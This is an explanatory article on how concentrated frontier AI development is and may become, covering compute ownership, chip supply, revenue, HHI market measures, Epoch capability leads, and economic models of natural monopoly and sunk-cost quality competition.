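# Consolidation of AI developers through cloud partnerships, acquisitions and state-backed projects

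## Why the number of AI developers matters

A small group of companies trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, but several also rent computing capacity from rivals, own shares in them, or build products on their models. AI developers consolidate when fewer of them make decisions independently. This can happen through a merger, a shareholding, a contract or a government order.

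Some forecasts of AI's effects depend on consolidation remaining limited. The rough argument is that as long as several developers stay close in ability, none can charge what it likes or refuse to sell, because its customers can go elsewhere. In these forecasts, AI then spreads through the economy as an input that firms buy, like electricity, and nobody gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower or dictate to all others. Much of this reasoning would fail if only one or two separate developers remained.

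### Training, compute and release

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them, repeating this on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both use computing capacity, or compute, which includes the chips, the data centres that house them and the time on them.

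Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. Paid use of its Claude models accounted for 27 percent of that, and the rest went to training, research, free users and other items.

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains models at or close to the best available capability. How it releases them affects how much power it keeps. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, all available to customers only through an application programming interface (API). Customers send requests over the internet but never hold the parameters, so the developer can raise the price or cut them off. A developer can also limit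 who can use a model. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass its verification. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

### How competition is supposed to spread power

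In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute a view they found among the heads of the leading laboratories, that AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up research and development (R&D). Which view is right affects how much power a single developer could gain. If research were the main source of AI's value, a developer could keep its best model to itself, use it for research and pull ahead of everyone else without selling anything. If most of the value lies in ordinary work, the developer has to sell to the firms that do that work.

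The argument that automating ordinary jobs is the way to produce the most value with AI rests mostly on evidence from the American economy. Official estimates show that privately financed R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year between 1988 and 2022 to total factor productivity growth, which is the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Including publicly funded research roughly doubles the figure to 0.4 points. Labour productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year over the same period, so research explains about a fifth of that growth. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D.

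One kind of research might be an exception, namely research on AI itself. A developer could run AI researchers that improve their own algorithms, which would let it run more of them on the same chips, and so on in a loop. Erdil and Barnett doubt that the loop would go far, because research needs experiments as well as ideas and experiments use compute. A standard formula from economics shows how such a limit works. Let R be research effort, human or artificial, let E be the quantity of experiments, and let σ measure how easily one can replace the other. Research output is then

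Y = (½R^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The equal weights are only for illustration. Erdil and Barnett use 0.7 for σ, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.43. If R starts equal to E and grows without limit while E stays fixed, R^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a ceiling of about five times its starting level. Erdil and Barnett reach a similar result: at 0.7 the loop dies out before efficiency has improved tenfold. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling. They know of no good estimate of σ for AI research and describe their evidence as low in quality, so they call a runaway loop unlikely but do not rule it out. This uncertainty is the weakest point in the argument, because a runaway loop is the most likely way for one developer to leave the others behind.

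*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* also argues that a researcher's job takes much more than reasoning. It estimates that AI could do only six of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists by abstract reasoning alone. The others require laboratory work, coordination with colleagues or the use of complex software. By the time AI could do the whole job, it could also do many ordinary jobs, so the public would see wide automation before automated science. Some of these obstacles have since shrunk. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 percent on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. But better computer use brings both automated research and automated office work closer, so it does not in itself contradict the claim about which comes first. The claim also does not rest on doubts about advanced AI. A co-author wrote, in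 reply to a comment on the paper's LessWrong copy, that he expects AI to match or exceed people in virtually every domain in the long run.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe many steps between a more capable model and any effect on society. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so a model cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion and names things that slow each stage. Factories, for example, had to reorganise before they benefited from electricity. He also cites early figures showing that about 40 percent of American adults used generative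 AI, but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. On this account, a better model gives its owner little power until other people have learned to use it and changed how they work.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think that AI developers' leads are short. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they write that the core techniques are well known and that adversaries, especially states, can match the frontier within months.

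None of the four directly discusses how many developers there will be, and Erdil and Barnett do not mention decisive advantage. The last step of the argument combines their claims with ordinary economics. If the money comes from selling to many buyers, and several sellers offer near substitutes, buyers can switch and sellers cannot dictate terms. Prices in late 2026 fit this argument. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic cut the price of its top model in November from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. However, one month of list prices is weak evidence, and two sellers following each other's prices would produce the same pattern.

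### Why the field may not stay competitive

Slow adoption would hold back even a single developer, since a monopolist also has to wait for hospitals and factories to change how they work. But its customers would have no other developer to switch to, so it could choose whom to sell to, set its price and keep its best model for itself. Broad automation would strengthen its position, because the more of the economy ran on its models, the more it could threaten to withhold. Erdil and Barnett's thesis about how AI will create value does not depend on the number of sellers.

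The conclusion therefore depends on the field staying competitive, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged that the commercial AI industry "seems poised to become less competitive over time", because the way the supply chain works, the economics of development and the industry's belief that bigger models are better all favour established technology companies. These companies control computing infrastructure, training data, models and the channels through which products reach users, and CSET's analysts think they have the means and the motive to use that control against competitors. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, adds that a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, and that the universities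 behind much of the underlying research can hardly get access to the resulting systems.

Both arguments rest on incentives. They explain why the number of developers could fall, and they would hold even in a year when it rose. The view that AI is a normal technology offers little reassurance, because a reader who expects AI to follow the path of earlier technologies could expect the number of developers to fall for that very reason. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that on their view it is normal for a new technology to create winner-take-all markets or powerful monopolies. Narayanan tells policymakers to worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence.

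### Four meanings of consolidation

In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, asked American policymakers to define acceptable levels of concentration in AI, from chips to applications. Any such definition has to specify what to count, because companies can become fewer in at least four senses. A field can consolidate in one sense while staying open in the others.

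In its plainest form, consolidation puts separate companies under a single owner. In September 2026 Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data, for $12.93 billion. Shivam (2026) reports in *AI in 2026* that the companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Hugging Face would no longer be independent, which matters because many developers of open-weight models distribute their work through it, but the number of frontier developers would stay the same.

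The people who control a company may not be the ones who own most of it. Mark Zuckerberg owns a minority of the shares in Meta, the parent company of Facebook, but his shares carry extra votes, so he decides the outcome of shareholder ballots. If one person held such votes in two AI developers, that person could set the course of both, even though a register of owners would show two companies with different shareholders and separate accounts. An investor can also own a large part of a developer and have no vote in its decisions.

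A company can also keep its owners and management and still depend on a single supplier. Apple announced in January 2026 that its future models would be based on Google's Gemini models under a multi-year agreement. Apple still runs its own devices and private cloud, and no shares changed hands in the arrangement Shivam describes. But Apple had fallen behind in AI, and the models behind its assistant Siri now come from a smartphone competitor. If Google demanded less favorable terms or ended the agreement, Apple would have to find another developer or catch up alone. Even a field of twenty companies would have a single point of failure if they all built on one developer's models.

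Finally, even if every developer keeps its own shareholders, staff and chips, one authority could decide which models reach the public. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn of this, arguing that to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands permanently, a government would need licences that give it continuing power over which models developers may release. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in both a few companies and American agencies. Some writers on AI safety want a central authority precisely because it could decide for everyone. A forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, holds that such an authority would need a strategic advantage over everyone else to enforce its rules.

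In late 2026 each developer still sets its own pace. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced six additional weeks of safety work before the company trains each new model. The rule runs until January, when Anthropic may extend it. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, notes that only a few months often separate the leading American developers, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. Anthropic could adopt the rule without anyone's approval, and its competitors were free not to follow.

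### The main companies in December 2026

Three American companies released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which had recently listed its shares on the stock exchange; and Google, with its Gemini 4 series. Meta develops the Muse models, and Elon Musk's xAI develops Grok. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from four of these companies in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Such counts reflect how busy the companies are but are a poor measure of their strength, since a developer may sell one model under two names, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, DeepSeek, and the companies behind GLM and Kimi. Several of them publish their models' weights.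 According to Dima, Anthropic estimates its lead over the large Chinese developers at six to 12 months.

Cloud providers rent computing capacity to AI developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest, and Oracle and CoreWeave are smaller competitors. The three largest now also design chips and train models, as Shivam describes. Amazon, which has long sold other companies' models, released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Microsoft remains OpenAI's partner but introduced seven models of its own in June, and its Maia 200 chip already handles part of the work for its Copilot assistant. Google has the widest reach of the three. It trains frontier models, runs a cloud business and makes its own tensor processing units (TPUs), for which it reported nearly 100 outside customers in November.

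Nvidia still supplies a large share of the chips that other AI companies use, even as its biggest customers try to reduce their need for them. Companies' roles also overlap in sales. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Google competes with Anthropic for users but also earns money when its cloud customers choose Anthropic's model.

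## How concentrated AI development is today

Google faces different competitors in AI models, cloud computing and chip design. How concentrated AI looks therefore depends on which market one measures and how one defines it.

### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. With shares in percent, the index ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with a 40 percent share adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each add a total of 400.

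Take an invented market in which four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the two smallest firms merge, the new firm holds 30 percent and contributes 900 points to the index, up from the 500 the two firms contributed separately. The index rises by 400, to 3,400. A merger of firms with shares of a and b percent raises the index by 2ab, which here is 2 × 20 × 10.

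Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800 points. They presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points. The hypothetical merger meets both conditions.

The merger would meet neither threshold in a wider market. Suppose the four firms sell access to their models, and many small suppliers of open-weight models together serve the same number of customers. If those suppliers belong to the same market, the four firms' shares halve, and they contribute 750 points instead of 3,000. The merger then adds exactly 100 points. To define the market, US authorities ask whether a single owner of all the products in it could profitably raise the price slightly, typically by 5 percent. If too many customers would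 switch to products outside it, the market is too narrow. For AI models, much depends on whether a company that writes software with Claude would accept an open-weight model instead.

### Models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on dozens of tests into one score, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at just over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

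In some of those changes, a developer overtook its own earlier model. The website Globaïa, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes from one developer to another. That count is more useful here because a company that replaces its own leading model keeps the lead, though the two counts may cover slightly different periods.

In late May 2026, the best models of four American developers scored within about 4 points of each other on Epoch AI's scale. The last row of the table lists the strongest open-weight model at the time, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

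| Developer | Best model | ECI score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the four American companies is uncertain. OpenAI took a little over eight months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that rate, the gap between first and fourth was perhaps four months of progress. All four have released newer models since, so the gap may have changed.

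The website Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes on which of two models answered better, gives a similar picture. According to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a note from a Japanese bank, the margin between first and tenth place is often statistically insignificant. But one developer can hold several of those places, so the ten closely ranked models may come from fewer than ten developers.

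The lead can change often even when only a few companies are able to take it. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. A race between the same few companies can be competitive while they keep overtaking each other, but it could become much less so if two of them merged.

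Open-weight models are the main check on those few companies, because nobody can withdraw them. How far they lag behind the leading model depends on how the lag is measured. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it refitted the index many times on random resamples of the test scores and counted the open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5 percent of the refits.

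The test is lenient, and the lag becomes six months if the open-weight model's central score must exceed that of the model it is catching up with. The average gap in score was 8 points, which OpenAI took eight months to gain, so the six-month figure looks closer to what a customer would notice. Epoch also says its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

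A lag of four to six months limits what frontier developers can charge for work that older models already do well. It does much less to protect customers who need the newest capabilities, for example to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do.

### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue figures are the most reliable, because the company filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing its shares. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI, which is still private, took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to an unnamed person whom Bloomberg quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

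A year earlier, OpenAI was ahead. The same person said that OpenAI's revenue had nearly tripled in twelve months, which implies about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was $1.4 billion. If these two companies were the whole market, its HHI would have fallen only from about 5,900 to about 5,300 while they swapped places. The change of leader is some of the best evidence that customers can and do move, but the HHI doesn't capture it because the index measures only how unequal the shares are at one moment.

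Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may be smaller than the quarterly figures suggest, because the two companies have calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that annualised revenue, a projection of recent sales over a full year, was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Earlier press reports had put it at about $70 billion. The higher number counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (AFP, in Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, which would put it nearly level with OpenAI's $70 billion. However, Anthropic's sales were growing, so its annualised revenue at the end of September was probably higher.

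*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said OpenAI's annualised revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the quarter. They largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. Nolan reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. That is firmer evidence of price competition than a month of matching list prices, though the filing does not separate discounts forced by competitors from those Anthropic chose to offer large buyers.

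Large buyers have some influence. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Anthropic's five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none accounted for more than 10 percent.

Revenue comparisons of this kind leave out much of the field. Google and Meta put their models into search, advertising and social networks, where they don't charge separately for the AI. Developers earn little or no money from open-weight models when other people run them. A developer could therefore have a large share of use but a small share of revenue.

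### Computing capacity

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone held around 25 percent. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American owners, and their share has been falling, Epoch AI found. Epoch AI makes these estimates by tracking chip purchases and converting each type of chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

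These large shares do not produce a high HHI. Google's 25 percent adds 625 points. The other four companies together hold about 46 percent, which would add about 530 points if split equally, for a total near 1,150. The most lopsided split, in which one company matches Google and another holds the remaining 21 percent, gives about 1,700. The many smaller owners add little. Under the American guidelines, AI chip ownership would not count as highly concentrated on most plausible splits.

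Total computing capacity is probably the wrong market to look at, however, because a developer without its own data centres needs capacity it can rent. Chips that Meta uses for its own products do not help such a developer. Google also uses some of its capacity for its Gemini models and internal needs rather than for outside customers, as Epoch AI points out. The market for rented capacity is therefore smaller than the total, and no public estimate gives each provider's share of it.

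According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing capacity they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. In principle, a newcomer could rent some of the rest.

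Computing capacity is expensive at short notice. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to capacity bought on short-term commitments. In its filing, quoted by Nolan, the company says this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Larger customers respond by signing long contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. A newcomer without comparable revenue could hardly sign such contracts.

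Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Their share of ownership may soon fall, however, because Anthropic is building its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, to replace short-term rentals. Estimates that stop in 2025 do not reflect this change.

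### Chips

Chip design is the most concentrated of the four levels. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A firm with more than half of a market adds over 2,500 points to the HHI by itself, which is well above the American threshold.

Google, the largest exception, gets about three quarters of its capacity from its own TPUs, while the other big owners rely mainly on Nvidia. Google holds 25 percent of the world total, so its TPUs account for about 19 percent. Nvidia's share can therefore be at most about 81 percent, and chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei reduce it further. Amazon designs its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, but by Epoch AI's estimates it still depends mostly on Nvidia.

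The estimates cover the chips that companies hold, including TPUs that Google never offered for sale. Nvidia's share would be higher if they counted only chips that a company can buy and install in its own data centre. That share would fall if Google sold more TPUs to outsiders, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them in 2026. About half of Nvidia's revenue from leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025 came from the same five big owners, so Nvidia also depends on the companies that are trying to replace it.

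Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture their advanced chips.

### Contested models, concentrated compute

Four American developers were close together on the ECI in May 2026, and five American companies own most of the chips. Google and Meta are in both groups. These counts do not strongly support the common summary that many companies compete over models while a few control the computing capacity.

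A lead in chip ownership lasts longer than a lead in models. The best model typically loses first place within weeks, while the five largest chip owners increased their combined share over nearly two years. A competitor that publishes a better algorithm still lacks their data centres. Competition over models may also narrow, because training costs favour developers that can pay for each new generation.

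OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on their suppliers more than the reverse, and could not train their next models without suppliers that develop competing ones. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. An HHI that treats these companies as fully independent will understate concentration. Still, Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which gives each supplier less leverage than a sole supplier would have.

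Developers also control how much of the contest over models outsiders can see. Epoch can score a model only if enough public test results exist for it. Its May 2026 list includes an unreleased AI mathematician from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, without a score. If a developer kept its strongest model for its own research, the ECI might still show several companies changing places every few weeks. Sales figures would not reveal the model either, because it would bring in no revenue directly.

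It would still need chips, which makes computing capacity the hardest thing to hide, but the public estimates are too coarse to detect it. The figure of 10 to 15 percent for OpenAI combines the capacity used for research, training and answering customers' requests, so a company could shift a large amount from customers to internal research without changing the total.

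## Why the cost of training favours few developers

A developer has to train a model before it can sell anything, and training costs the same whether ten people or ten million use the model. Training is therefore a fixed cost, while answering requests is a variable cost because it rises with every request. Training is also a sunk cost, meaning that the developer cannot recover the money by leaving the market. It can resell its chips, but not the computing time it used to train a model that has no buyers.

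The number of developers that can survive depends on how large fixed costs are relative to the market, and on whether those costs rise as the market grows. High fixed costs alone do not limit a market to a few firms. Most countries have several airlines, for example, even though airlines have high fixed costs.

### Scale, scope and natural monopoly

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) examines how these costs might shape the industry. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. Its fixed costs are computing power, data, skilled staff, energy and other infrastructure. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of over $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and warn that many estimates of computing costs leave out the trial runs before the final training run. Adapting a finished model to one customer costs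 far less, and the customer usually supplies the data.

These costs create economies of scale, in which the average cost of an answer falls as the developer sells more of them. If training costs $100 million and the model gives a billion answers, each answer has to bring in ten cents to cover the training. At 100 billion answers, each has to bring in only a tenth of a cent. A newcomer with few customers would have to charge more or lose money until it caught up. Foundation models also have economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code with only minor changes.

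A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. In symbols, for any split of the output Q into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of producing a given output. Suppose training costs $1 billion and answering every request in the market costs $5 billion. One developer could do it all for $6 billion. Two developers with equivalent models would spend $7 billion, because each would have to train its own. Vipra and Korinek note that a single producer would in principle be the most efficient arrangement, but that it would also have substantial market power.

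Vipra and Korinek (2023) predicted a tendency towards natural monopoly for the most capable models and intense competition among less capable ones. They thought computing costs in 2023 were too low to keep newcomers out for long, but that larger models would create a real barrier. Far fewer engineers could build frontier models than less advanced ones, so a newcomer aiming for the frontier would also have to hire people away from the leaders. A year later, however, Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) described fierce competition among the leading developers.

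### Testing for a natural monopoly

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), a report for RAND, an American research organisation, applies criteria for a natural monopoly to the market for models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers adapted general criteria to the way developers produce foundation models. The criteria are whether the products are alike, whether there are economies of scale and scope, how much of the cost is sunk, and whether there are network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The researchers class computing capacity, training data and research as fixed costs, and inference as a less significant variable cost. They also expect barriers to entry to rise if large developers and the owners of computing capacity integrate.

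The weakest argument concerns network effects, in which more users generate more training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Vipra and Korinek considered this effect minor compared with economies of scale. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that it may have weakened further, because developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Progress therefore depends more on how many good practice environments engineers build than on how many conversations a developer collects.

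Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, also dispute the importance of fixed costs. They are responding to two legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly and that governments should act early. Goldstein and Salib argue that the training cost should be judged relative to the size of the market. They compare perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 with about $5 billion to answer users' requests and more than $13 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2025. This could still be a natural monopoly by the strict definition, because a second developer with an equivalent model would add $1 billion to total costs. But that extra cost will not keep out an entrant that expects to win a fair share of such a market.

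Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which only about $2.4 billion went on paid use of its models. The other $6.5 billion also covers free users, so it is not all fixed cost, but it is nearly three times the cost of serving paying customers. In Goldstein and Salib's figures, by contrast, training costs a fifth as much as answering requests. Part of the difference is that they count a single training run, while a developer that wants to stay at the frontier also pays for experiments, failed runs and the next model.

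### Why a larger market may not have room for more firms

A market that grows while the cost of entry stays the same will attract more firms. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), showed why this can fail when firms choose how much to sink. His argument starts with the simple case. Customers spend a total of S on a product, and N identical firms make it at a cost of c per unit. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. An extra unit earns the market price p but also pushes that price down, so it brings the firm only p(1 − 1/N). Each firm expands until this equals c, which gives

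p = cN/(N − 1)

At this price a firm keeps a fraction 1/N of its sales as profit. Its sales are S/N, so its profit is S/N². If entering the market costs a fixed sum σ (a different quantity from the σ in the formula for research output), firms keep entering until the profit only just covers it:

S/N² = σ, so N = √(S/σ)

With σ = 1, a market of size 100 has room for 10 firms and a market of size 10,000 has room for 100. Concentration falls towards zero as the market grows.

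Now let firms spend money on quality, for example through research or advertising. Customers buy whichever product offers the most quality per dollar. A firm that wants quality u has to sink

F(u) = σ + (a/γ)(u^γ − 1)

The lowest quality is u = 1, which costs only σ. The parameter a sets the cost of the first improvements, and γ sets how fast the cost climbs after that. At high quality, making the product 1 percent better costs about γ percent more. If a firm's product is r times as good as those of its N − 1 equal rivals, its share of sales is

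share = 1 − (N − 1)/(1 + (N − 1)r)

and its profit before sunk costs is S times the square of that share. Each firm raises its quality until a further small improvement would cost as much as it brings in. When all firms end up with the same quality, this means

2S(N − 1)²/N³ = a·u^γ

Firms also keep entering until profit covers the sunk cost, so S/N² = F(u). In a very large market they push quality so high that σ becomes negligible and F(u) is close to (a/γ)u^γ. Then a·u^γ is close to γS/N². Putting this into the condition for quality makes S cancel out:

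2(N − 1)²/N = γ, or N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

The number of firms now depends only on γ. It is about 2.6 if γ is 2 and about 6.9 if γ is 10, however large the market becomes. The extra sales pay for better products instead of more firms.

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, restate Sutton's equations and work through an example with a = 300, σ = 101 and γ = 2. In this example, firms start to compete on quality when market size reaches about 1,000. The table compares the resulting number of firms with the number there would be if σ were the only sunk cost. Fractions of a firm have no literal meaning, but they show the trend.

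| Market size S | Firms if σ is the only sunk cost | Firms if they also compete on quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1,015 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.5 | 2.6 |

Customers are not necessarily worse off when there are fewer developers. In Ford and Stern's example, prices rise slightly as firms drop out, but quality rises much faster, so customers get more for each dollar as the market grows. The calculation excludes any harm from having fewer independent firms.

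### Which case AI resembles

Only four American developers were close together at the top of Epoch AI's index in May 2026. There would be room for many more if $100 million, the estimated cost of training GPT-4, were still enough to reach the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. In a market of that size, Sutton's formula for a fixed entry cost gives √(108/0.1), or about 33 developers.

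Training frontier models has become much more expensive. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* reports that the compute AI laboratories use for these models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year over 15 years, and projects that this will continue for at least three to five more years. Five more years at that rate would multiply the compute by more than a thousand. Spending grows more slowly than compute because chips also become cheaper. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI that the computing cost of the largest models doubles every eight months, which is nearly threefold a year. Developers choose to spend this much because better models attract customers, as in Sutton's model of competition on quality.

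Diminishing returns limit how far this reduces the number of developers. Goldstein and Salib write that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute. If it takes a hundredfold increase, γ is about 6.6, because 2 to the power of 6.6 is roughly 100, and Sutton's formula gives about five developers. If it takes a thousandfold increase, the formula gives nearly seven. Steeper diminishing returns leave room for more developers because each gains less by outspending its rivals.

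These numbers are rough, and they assume that customers value a model in proportion to its measured performance. Customers may value a small advantage much more, for example when the better model finds a software vulnerability first. If value rose with the square of performance, γ would halve to 3.3 and the number of developers would fall to about three. No one has measured this relationship well enough to say which figure is right. But all of these values of γ give fewer than ten frontier developers, and a larger market would not raise that number.

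Goldstein and Salib put more weight on the developers just behind the frontier. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI's researchers that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a six-month-old model would cost about 60 percent of what its developer paid, which does not support their claim that catching up after six months is cheap. Their main example, DeepSeek's V3, is more impressive. Released in late 2024, it far outperformed GPT-4, and its training run cost just over $5 million, a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated cost. At the estimated rate, the cost would have fallen only to about a sixth in the 21 months between the two releases.

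Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the $5 million excludes the research that made the training run possible, but they answer that anyone can now repeat the run at that price. Diminishing returns to compute also help followers. If doubling performance takes a hundredfold increase in compute, a developer with half the leader's compute can reach about 90 percent of its performance. Followers, including those that publish their models' weights, can therefore take over the leader's older business without reaching the frontier. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do.

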